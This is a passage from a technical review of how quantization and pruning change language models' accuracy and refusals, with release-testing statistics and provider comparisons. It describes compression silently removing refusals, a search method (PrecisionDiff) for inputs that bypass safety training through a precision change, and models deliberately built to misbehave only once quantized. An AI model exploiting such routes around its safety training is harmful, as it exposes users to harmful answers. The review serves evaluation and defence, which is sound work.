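$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is a weight based on how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average, which gave a score of 0.43.

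Versions that score 0.10 or more get a direct safety test. This rule flagged all ten cases in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 versions, but Kadadekar set the weights, scaling and cutoff using the same 45 versions. Refitting the weights with one version left out at a time gave the same result. However, other formats of the same model stayed in the data during this check, and the features and cutoff didn't change. The rate of distinct openings alone flagged nine of the ten cases. Kadadekar describes the screen as a way to prioritize tests, not as proof of safety, and advises recalibrating it for other setups.

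The screen also saves little work, because it needs both versions' answers to harmful prompts, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly. Part of its success may be circular, because a phrase matcher can miss a refusal in unfamiliar words, and the same change in wording raises the RTSI.

### Lost refusals and new ones

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested models meant for phones and other local devices and found much smaller changes. They gave 100 harmful prompts to six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, before and after compressing them. They report how many prompts switched between refusal and compliance, and how many of those switched from refusal to compliance. The rest must have switched from compliance to refusal.

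| Model | 4-bit NF4: lost | New | Net | 20% of weights pruned: lost | New | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | +11 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | +2 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Across the six models, refusals rose by 12 in 600 with NF4 and fell by 4 in 600 with pruning. These net changes don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Dutta and colleagues found similar flips on ordinary benchmarks, where most changes canceled out. The lost refusals still matter, because a new refusal of one request doesn't undo a harmful answer to another.

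The method for counting refusals was crude. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous", so a harmful answer that opened with a warning would have counted as safe.

The contrast with Kadadekar is sharpest for Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate at 4 bits rose 11 points in one study and fell 62 to 68 points in the other. The studies used different quantization methods, prompts, software and ways of counting refusals, and the choice of 4-bit format alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points. Other work also finds changes in both directions. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

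Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had people judge the safety of models' answers, which neither of the other studies did. They wrote 1,067 difficult test questions, assessed 66 quantized versions of four models and released human ratings of 4,268 answers. The human ratings largely matched those of a judge model, which is some reassurance about studies that rely on judge models.

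No quantization method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, QUIK was safest for Llama-3.1-8B but did poorly for Mistral-7B, for which AWQ was safest. Although it was the safest, the QUIK version of Llama was the least accurate of the three 4-bit versions on questions that require combining facts (65.5%, against 67.2% with AWQ). Losses were usually small at 4 bits and larger at 2 bits.

Kharinaev and colleagues also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. It did not distinguish the original Llama from an "abliterated" copy, altered to stop it refusing requests. The 4-bit versions scored higher on average than the originals. A model can evidently pick the safe option on a test and still comply with a harmful request, so this kind of test can miss the loss of refusals entirely.

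Studies also disagree about whether training a model for low precision protects its safety. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every method they tested reduced safety and that methods applied after training reduced it most. Kharinaev and colleagues found that some methods involving training, including QLoRA, were among the less safe. The training data may explain the difference, since further training can weaken refusals even without quantization.

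Refusals seem to survive the loss of layers better than some other abilities. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5 to 25% of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a model that answers everything scores 50%. The models kept 29 to 64% of their margin above 50%, but at most 7% of their scores in mathematics and calling software tools.

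### Larger models and compressed caches

Safety results for larger models are scarce. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, but quantized only the key-value (KV) cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They measured the share of requests refused by the original model that the quantized version complied with. This figure leaves out new refusals, so it can overstate the net change in refusals.

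The clearest silent failure in these tests was Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, which any deployer measuring it would notice. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose to 31.0.

Larger size helped preserve safety but didn't guarantee it. The 24B Mistral-Small stayed safe at 4 bits, while the 7B Mistral didn't, but even Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Most of the loss can also come from removing a single bit of precision. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

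Heavy compression can also make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, a 9-billion-weight Yi model complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and it refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%. A test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

As with reasoning, the number of bits is a poor predictor of how much safety a model loses. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. It lost only 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced levels.

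### Why refusals might be more fragile than fluency

The first few words of a model's answer largely determine whether it refuses or complies. When a refusal and a compliant opening are almost equally likely, a small error from compression can change the whole answer. Perplexity weights all words equally, including these. Methods such as GPTQ also rely on sample text that usually contains few harmful requests.

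Xu and colleagues add a geometric argument. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on a small number of directions among the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. They define

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average signal energy per refusal dimension}}{\text{average signal energy per dimension overall}}.$$

If quantization adds equal noise to every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is $\alpha$ times the overall ratio. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 100 times lower than the overall ratio. Xu and colleagues suggest values between 0.001 and 0.01, but they chose this range because it would explain the gap between lost refusals and perplexity.

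The experiments better support a related idea, that outliers elsewhere in a layer coarsen the step size for the values that refusal depends on. They compared one shared step size with a separate step size for each channel in each model's most sensitive layer. Separate step sizes preserved more than 70% of the refusals lost with a shared one in five models, including Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, and 30 to 70% in four others.

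Attempts to locate refusal in a few components have been less successful. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that also accept images. In a test with half the weights pruned, the coherent refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 "safety-critical" components and 32.6% after removing random ones.

Pruning can make a model safer, so refusal is not always the first thing a model loses when weights are removed. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that were more active when a model wrote unsafe answers than when it wrote safe ones, and removed about 3% of all weights on that basis. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17% in Mistral-7B, from 24.2% to 4.33% in a model with 12 billion weights, and from 15.8% to 3.83% in one with 23 billion.

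Some of this gain came from the models refusing more requests of all kinds. Mistral-7B refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of ten. Refusals of harmless requests rose less in the larger models, by about 8 percentage points in each.

A cruder version of the method, which pruned 3% evenly in one pass, also halved the unsafe rate, to 11.2%. But usefulness fell sharply to 2.70, so a low rate of harmful answers may only mean that a model can no longer answer anything well.

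These results show that removing weights doesn't have to weaken refusal, but they don't establish that ordinary pruning is safe, because ordinary pruning doesn't choose weights this way. The same study also has a reassuring result for mild quantization, with an 8-bit Mistral-7B giving unsafe answers 20.7% of the time, slightly less often than the original.

All of this concerns accidental damage, but people can also exploit compression deliberately, by preparing a model that misbehaves only after someone quantizes it.

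### Building safety into compression

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantization software tries to preserve. Their method compares the quantized model with the chat model it came from and with the base model, which is the version before instruction and safety training. It adjusts a transformation applied before rounding so as to minimize

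$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - 0.75\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}).$$

The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions toward the chat model's, using the chat model's 500 most probable tokens. The second pushes them away from the base model's, using the 500 tokens on which the base and chat models differ most, where safety training probably had an effect.

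With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench using the new method and 57.5 using the best existing one, compared with 62.6 before quantization. The new method therefore recovered about half the loss. Perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41, and converting a 7-billion-parameter model took about 26 minutes instead of 22. For Qwen2-7B, the SafetyBench gain was only 0.3 points.

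These gains are hard to interpret because SafetyBench couldn't detect the abliterated Llama. The score also changed erratically with the strength of the second term. Wee and colleagues got 58.7 at a strength of 0.2, 58.1 at 0.5 and 60.1 at 0.75, so part of the 2.6-point gain may come from picking the best setting. However, they also report that Qwen2-7B resisted harmful prompts better, which is more direct evidence of improved safety.

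*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair damage from fine-tuning, which can weaken a chat model's refusals, especially if the training data include harmful examples. The method first trains a simple classifier for each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations in the original chat model. When it quantizes the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, it keeps activations for harmless prompts close to their previous values and pushes those for harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

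The harmfulness score of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, averaged over training sets with 0 to 20% harmful examples. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.7 points. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy (2.3 and 1.5 points), and their harmfulness scores fell from above 60% to below 6%. The repair took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so it's unclear whether the method has the side effect that Si and colleagues found.

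*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies a pruning system that chooses which channels to skip for each batch of prompts. The modified system compares the activations with stored patterns for harmful and harmless prompts. If the activations are closer to the harmful patterns, it keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts, on the assumption that these include the channels responsible for refusal.

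With 30% of channels pruned, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% under the ordinary method at the same compute. It still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the requests in one comparison with the unpruned model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the wrong-acceptance rate is 21.6% in the paper's text, compared with 35.3% for the ordinary method, but 25.4% and 31.3% in its table.

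Xu and colleagues use a simpler repair for the KV cache. They find the layers where quantization causes the greatest loss of refusals, then keep those layers at 16 bits or quantize them in smaller groups, each with its own step size. This takes about 35 minutes of computing, typically adds 0 to 7% to memory use, and adds less than 1% to delay. In the best case, it recovered 97% of the lost refusals. Using smaller groups alone helped unreliably in models where many layers contributed to the loss.

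## Comparing a compressed model with its original before release

A deployer who has both versions of a model can give them the same questions and compare the answers one by one. This can reveal much smaller losses than comparing two average scores. It also shows which answers changed, so someone can read them.

### The paired test

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two versions disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the original gets right, and $c$ the number that only the compressed version gets right. If compression does no harm overall, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that $b+c$ fair tosses would give at least $b$ heads:

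$$p = \frac{1}{2^{b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real loss.

Suppose the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the compressed version gets 675.

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 35 | 265 |

There are 95 disagreements, so an even split would be about 47 or 48 each way. The chance of 60 or more going against the compressed version is

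$$p = \frac{1}{2^{95}}\sum_{k=60}^{95}\binom{95}{k} \approx 0.007.$$

A harmless change would produce a result this bad less than once in a hundred tests.

Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000} + \frac{0.675 \times 0.325}{1000}} \approx 0.0207.$$

The drop of 0.025 is 1.21 times this standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the same loss would look like chance. This calculation allows for one version getting harder questions than the other, which can't happen when both answer the same questions. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{95}/1000 \approx 0.0097$, less than half as large.

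A 95% confidence interval estimates the size of the loss, which the p-value doesn't measure. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 points.

### Small losses in real models

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with its key-value (KV) cache and attention calculations in 8-bit floating point. Over 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The original was right on 1,241 questions that the 8-bit version got wrong, and the reverse was true of 1,042, which gives a p-value of 0.0000169. Treating the two models' totals as independent would have given about 0.04. The score fell on three benchmarks, stayed the same on two and rose on one, so a table of scores would have left a reader unsure whether the 8-bit version was worse.

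Kübler and colleagues combine the results from several benchmarks in three ways. The first pools all the questions, the second takes the benchmark with the most significant drop and corrects for having picked the worst, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They raise an alarm if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05.

The smallest loss they highlight is 0.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B with the same kind of cache. Their claim that the method can "confidently" attribute such a small drop to real damage is too strong. The pooled p-value was 0.025, and one of the other two tests missed the threshold. They compared 13 quantized or pruned versions with their originals, so a false positive with a p-value that low wouldn't be surprising.

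They also made four changes that shouldn't affect quality: running the same model again, using different software, using one chip instead of eight, and using an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, but the test flagged none of the changes, and the lowest p-value was 0.56.

A deployer who has many versions to test can save computation by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, since questions on which both versions agree don't affect the result. To identify questions unlikely to flip, Kübler and colleagues ran the original ten times on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions contained 86% of a 4-bit version's flips and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. Kübler and colleagues don't mention that removing questions the original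 always gets right may hide losses that the test should find, because those questions can flip only from right to wrong.

### Why finding no difference isn't enough

With few questions, the paired test detects only large losses. If a deployer asks 100 questions and gets $b = 6$ and $c = 3$, the p-value is 0.25, so the 3-point drop could be real or due to chance.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, proposes that the deployer decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, for example 2 points either way. The compressed version passes only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. In the example with 1,000 questions, this interval runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points, so the version fails.

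The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate $f$ and the margin $m$:

$$n \approx \frac{6.18\,f}{m^2}.$$

This gives a compressed version that is as good as the original an 80% chance of passing. With flips at 9.5%, as in the example, a 2-point margin takes about 1,470 questions and a 1-point margin about 5,900. A version that is slightly worse but still within the margin needs more questions for the same chance of passing.

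A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. At a 2-point margin and the flip rates that Singh found typical of compressed models, MMLU needs 2,164 questions and the harder GPQA needs 749, because fewer GPQA answers flip. GSM8K needs 1,184, so its 1,319 test problems are just enough. But at the higher flip rates that Singh saw in a quarter of cases, GSM8K would need at least 3,068.

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the newer part of the collection, which covers Red Hat's quantized Llama 3.1 models, 17% of comparisons gave enough evidence to conclude that the models were equal to within 2 points, and 6% showed a detectable difference. The other 78% had too few questions to show either. Many cover small subtasks,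 so pooling them would help.

Singh audited 16 published claims of equal quality and found that none stated a margin in advance. This omission doesn't make the claims wrong, and of the 11 that gave enough information to check, 10 had used enough questions for a 2-point margin.

### Worse, or only different

Kübler and colleagues disagree with Dutta and colleagues about what a deployer should measure. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so both its ability and its distance from the original matter. They measure this distance with flips and KL divergence.

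Kübler and colleagues reply that accuracy is enough if people test it properly. In their view, Dutta and colleagues had no good reason to call drops of up to 2% negligible, since a test with enough questions often shows that such drops are real. They also point out that flips occur without any compression, so a flip rate alone can't show damage. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B illustrate this:

| Version | Flip rate | Only original right | Only compressed right | Pooled p-value |
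|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit floating-point cache and attention | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |

A rule that rejected any version with more than 5% flips would reject both, although only the second shows a loss.

That answers the narrower question of whether the model got worse. But the original flipped at most 2.8% of its answers when it was rerun with harmless changes, so most of the 8.7% in the first row probably reflects a real change in behavior. Kübler and colleagues say there is no principled way to set an expected flip rate, but the rate in their reruns of the original is a reasonable choice.

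An imbalance between $b$ and $c$ is evidence that the compressed model is worse at the tested task, while a total $b+c$ well above the original's own noise is evidence only that the model is different. A company that uses the model to sort invoices and tests it on its own invoices can rely on accuracy alone. A company whose customers have built products around particular answers also needs the flip rate. So does one that can't predict what users will ask, because gains and losses that balance on a benchmark may not balance on its users' questions.

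### Comparing probabilities on reasoning text

Accuracy and flips both require questions with known answers. KL divergence doesn't, so a deployer can measure it on the kind of reasoning that users will actually request. The original model first writes solutions to a set of real prompts. Both models then process this same text, and the software compares their probabilities for the next token at each position:

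$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

where $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token $v$ at position $t$.

Suppose the next token is a digit. The original gives 4 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. 4 is still the most probable token in both models, but if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the compressed model will write 6 four times as often as the original.

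Both models have to process the same text, as they did in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. If each wrote its own, they would be continuing different solutions after the first word that differed. The drawback is that the comparison doesn't show how the compressed model's mistakes would affect the rest of its solution, so a wrong digit that would have ruined the solution counts as one divergent position among thousands.

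*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this comparison that gives both models the full prompt but measures divergence only on the response. Including the prompt would dilute the average with text the model never has to write. The method also stores only the original model's 60 most probable tokens at each position, which cuts the record for Qwen3.6-35B from about 485 KB to 480 bytes per position.

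High divergence is a useful warning of lower benchmark scores, but divergence is a poor way to choose among versions that all score well. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a programming model with 24 billion weights. Across all versions, those with higher divergence on Wikipedia text tended to score lower on benchmarks (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations weakened to −0.07 and −0.23. Some of this weakening is unavoidable, because scores so close together differ largely by chance. Measuring divergence on responses gave much the same result.

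Divergence correlated with the number of changed answers even among the versions closest to the original (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral). Like the flip rate, it mainly measures how much a compressed model differs from the original. A deployer can use it to discard badly damaged versions before running slower tests.

KL divergences from different models or texts aren't directly comparable. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The same divergence could come with up to four times as many changed token choices in one combination of model and text as in another. Within one combination, the number of changed choices grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence about doubles the changes.

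Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the digit example it is 0.3. It is easier to interpret because its average over a text nearly equals the share of positions where the most probable token changes (the median ratio was 1.05).

The calculation can also go wrong. KL divergence is never negative, so a negative result is a sign of rounding error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. Computing the divergence directly from the models' raw scores avoided the problem at 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point precision.

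### Searching for disagreements

A test on a fixed set of prompts can miss rare inputs that make the two versions behave very differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, built PrecisionDiff, a program that searches for such inputs. They applied it to 50 harmful requests to find inputs that a model refuses at one precision and complies with at another. FP16 in the table is a 16-bit floating-point format, like BF16, while INT16 and INT8 store whole numbers.

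| Refuses at | Complies at | Requests for which the search succeeded, average of four models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP16 | 84.0% | 68–96% |
| BF16 | INT16 | 83.4% | 64–94% |
| INT16 | INT8 | 99.5% | 98–100% |

Two copies at the same precision gave identical outputs, so the difference in precision must have caused the disagreements. Outputs differed even between two 16-bit formats that most deployers treat as interchangeable.

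Wang and colleagues write that over two-thirds of harmful queries can bypass a model's safety training through a change of precision alone. Their program searched specifically for inputs with this effect, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Random search found such inputs for only 2% of requests in one model and none in another. Ordinary users would therefore rarely come across one, but a determined attacker might.

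The results also don't show that lower precision is always less safe. In a shorter search, the program found inputs that were refused in BF16 but answered in FP16 for 62 to 92% of requests, depending on the model, and inputs with the reverse result for 52 to 72%. The boundary between refusal and compliance seems to differ slightly between the two formats. Wang and colleagues judged compliance by the opening of each answer, so some answers they counted as compliant may have contained nothing harmful. The models were older, those in the main tests had about 7 billion weights, and no comparison used fewer than 8 bits.

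### A release test

The deployer should set the acceptable margin before testing and score both versions with the same program. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. The deployer should also test the exact file that users will get. In another of Singh's experiments, compressing models again with a different random sample of text reversed the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ in five of eight cases.

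The deployer should first run the original model twice and count how many answers change without compression, separately for each kind of task. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B, 328 of the 331 flips came from a mathematics test, where 6.6% of answers flipped, and four of the other five benchmarks had none. Few changes between the two runs make later differences easier to interpret, but they don't show that the compressed model is any good.

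The deployer should next test long multi-step tasks, because a compressed version that does well on school mathematics can still lose many points on competition problems. Sets of hard problems are usually small, so the deployer should collect several answers to each problem, but can't count those answers as separate questions. If the 100-question test with $b = 6$ and $c = 3$ gave the same answers ten times and the deployer counted 1,000 questions, the p-value would fall from 0.25 to about 0.001 without any new information.

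Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's repeated scores on each question and take the difference. They then swap the versions' labels at random, question by question, and check how often this gives an average difference at least as large as the real one. With 24 answers per question, they found no significant loss in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an 8-bit cache, which scored 65.4% compared with 65.6% for the original.

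If a compressed model passes a test on long tasks, the result applies only to problems of similar kind and length, and a small set of problems can rule out only large losses. With 30 problems, one answer to each and a flip rate of 10%, Singh's formula gives a margin of about 14 points.

A deployer's rare cases, such as obscure products, unusual document types or less common languages, need a separate test because a pooled result can hide a loss in one category. In Kübler and colleagues' results, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights looked unharmed overall, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4, and the test for the worst benchmark gave a p-value of 0.014. They don't discuss this result, although it counts as an alarm under their own rule. It may be a false alarm, and asking more questions of that kind is the way to check. Passing a test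 on a small category is weak evidence, because even if none of 30 cases gets worse, the true rate of loss could be almost 10%.

During all of these runs, the software should record each answer's length and whether the model finished it, since longer or endless reasoning can be a sign of damage. The deployer should compare medians as well as averages. Counting words such as "wait" and "but" may also help. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, the tokens with the greatest divergence, many of them hesitation words, were 0.57 times as common as the mostly mathematical tokens with the least divergence. This ratio rose to 1.15 with 3-bit AWQ weights.

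Both versions also need to be tested with the output limit that users will have. Cutting gpt-oss-20b's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its score by 7 points without any compression. Even when outputs are a normal length, the reasoning in them can still be unsound.

Safety needs direct tests because good quality scores don't show that a model is safe. The paired test works here too, with $b$ as the number of harmful requests that only the original refuses and $c$ as the number that only the compressed version refuses. But new refusals don't make up for lost ones, so someone should also read every answer that replaced a refusal. The test should include harmless requests, since a damaged model may refuse those more often. If there are many versions, Kadadekar's screen based on refusal wording can help decide which to test first. A pass covers only the requests tested, and a search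 like PrecisionDiff's might still find others that only the compressed version answers.

Finally, the deployer should repeat the long tasks and safety tests on the same chips, software and settings that will serve users. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check of the same file in other software showed a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. A deployer who tested the file only in the other software and then served it in vLLM would have missed most of the drop.

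The original may not fit on the cheaper hardware, which is often the reason for compressing it. The comparison then mixes the effects of compression with those of changing machines. Running the compressed version on both machines shows how much of the difference comes from the machine. A pass applies only to the combination of model, hardware and serving software tested, so the deployer should repeat the test after updating the software.

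## Evidence from services in use

People who use a model through a hosted service usually know its name but not the precision, hardware or software behind it. Comparing services can show them that one gives worse answers than another, but seldom why. Besides the number format, each provider chooses output limits, default settings and the software that turns a conversation into a prompt. A mistake in any of these can look like damage from compression.

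### What providers disclose about precision

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes users' requests to many providers. It labels each endpoint (the network address through which a provider serves a model) with a number format, and users can choose which formats to accept. One of the twelve labels is "unknown". OpenRouter's documentation page *Provider Routing* warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts.

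Other listings have similar gaps. For GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, Artificial Analysis lists FP8 for DeepInfra, SiliconFlow and several other providers, and FP4 for Together.ai. It lists no format for Fireworks, Baseten or Google. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) compares 26 providers of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and leaves the format blank for some of them.

The same label can also mean different things for different models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights, so an "fp4" endpoint may be serving the original. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in FP8, so an "fp4" endpoint for that model must be serving a converted version. In either case, a buyer cannot tell from the label whether the provider also compressed the key-value (KV) cache, or which conversion method it used.

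Providers could disclose more about how they run their models. The hosting company Umans publishes the exact version of the weights behind each model it offers, as Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* describes. Developers of closed models usually don't disclose the precision their models run at.

### An early case of blaming the wrong cause

In November 2024, Paul Gauthier tested several versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the code-editing benchmark for Aider, his programming tool. In *Quantization matters*, Willison (2024) reported that the 16-bit model scored 71.4% and a 4-bit version in the Q4_K_M format scored 53.4%. A loss that large would be surprising, because the same format barely lowered scores on school mathematics in Kurt's tests on a smaller model.

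Most of the 18-point gap came from mistakes in the test. According to Aider's *Details matter with open source models* (2024), which gives the corrected results, Gauthier had used some wrong model files and had run some tests with the default context limit of Ollama, the program serving the model. When a conversation exceeded that limit of about 2,000 tokens, Ollama dropped the oldest messages without reporting an error.

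| Version | Score | Edits in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, Ollama | 71.4% | 90.2% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M), Ollama | 66.9% | 94.0% |
| 4-bit, MLX (software for Apple computers) | 72.2% | 88.7% |
| 2-bit, Ollama | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| 16-bit, Ollama with the 2,000-token limit | 51.9% | 46.2% |

The corrected loss for Q4_K_M is 4.5 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 133 problems, so the loss would be a difference of six problems in single runs. The other 4-bit version scored slightly higher than the 16-bit one. An uncompressed model with the short limit scored lower than the 4-bit version that had first seemed to perform badly.

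Aider's report doesn't specify which of the two mistakes produced the 53.4%. The short limit can't have affected every early run, because Willison's figures already include a score of 71.4% for the 16-bit model in Ollama. One way to tell the causes apart is to compare the shares of edits written in the correct format, shown in the last column of the table. Even the 2-bit version wrote more than 90% of its edits correctly formatted, while the model that kept losing the start of the conversation wrote fewer than half that way.

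### One model, many scores

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME competition 32 times through each of eleven providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) collects the results and some of the explanations. The median score was 93.3%, or 28 of 30 problems, at six providers and 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure.

Azure's old version of vLLM ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model always reasoned at medium effort even though the test was set to high. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3%. The model's weights were not at fault, but until the update customers were getting fluent answers that were wrong more often.

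The lowest score, 36.7%, was from CompactifAI, a service that sells heavily compressed models. Its provider had promised in a press release that the models "retain original accuracy" at 50 to 80% lower cost. Compression is the most likely reason for a loss of 17 problems in 30, as Willison also thinks, but nobody ruled out a settings error like Azure's.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a wider comparison on GPQA-Diamond. The choice of provider caused more variation in scores than anything else Epoch AI examined. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed fewer output tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI counted a request as wrong if it still failed after retries, so part of the variation reflects reliability rather than reasoning. Providers did noticeably worse with a recent model, GLM-4.6, than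 with an established one.

OpenRouter's staff also see most of these differences as launch problems. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that the spread for gpt-oss-120b had narrowed considerably by September, and that the one provider serving DeepSeek 3.1 in 4 bits was competitive with the rest. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on the quality of tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as search a database. Oliva more often blames the parser, the program that extracts these requests from the model's text.

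This is good evidence against assuming that every weak endpoint is over-compressed. It is weaker evidence that quantization does no harm, because the controlled experiments found the largest losses on tasks other than tool calls and GPQA-Diamond. OpenRouter also sells access to these providers, and Clark held back the full dataset to give them time to improve. Oliva mentions that a provider occasionally uses 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks, a possible sign of damage that accuracy scores would not show. The extra tokens could come from looping, padding or a quirk of the software.

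### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot began testing other companies' endpoints after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own endpoint. It measures whether the provider's model calls tools on the same requests:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of requests on which both endpoints call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the provider's does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's does. It also measures schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

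In the November 15, 2025 results for K2 0905, Moonshot's own endpoint averaged an F1 score of 84% against itself when Moonshot repeated the test. The score was below 100% because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%.

| Endpoint or software | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
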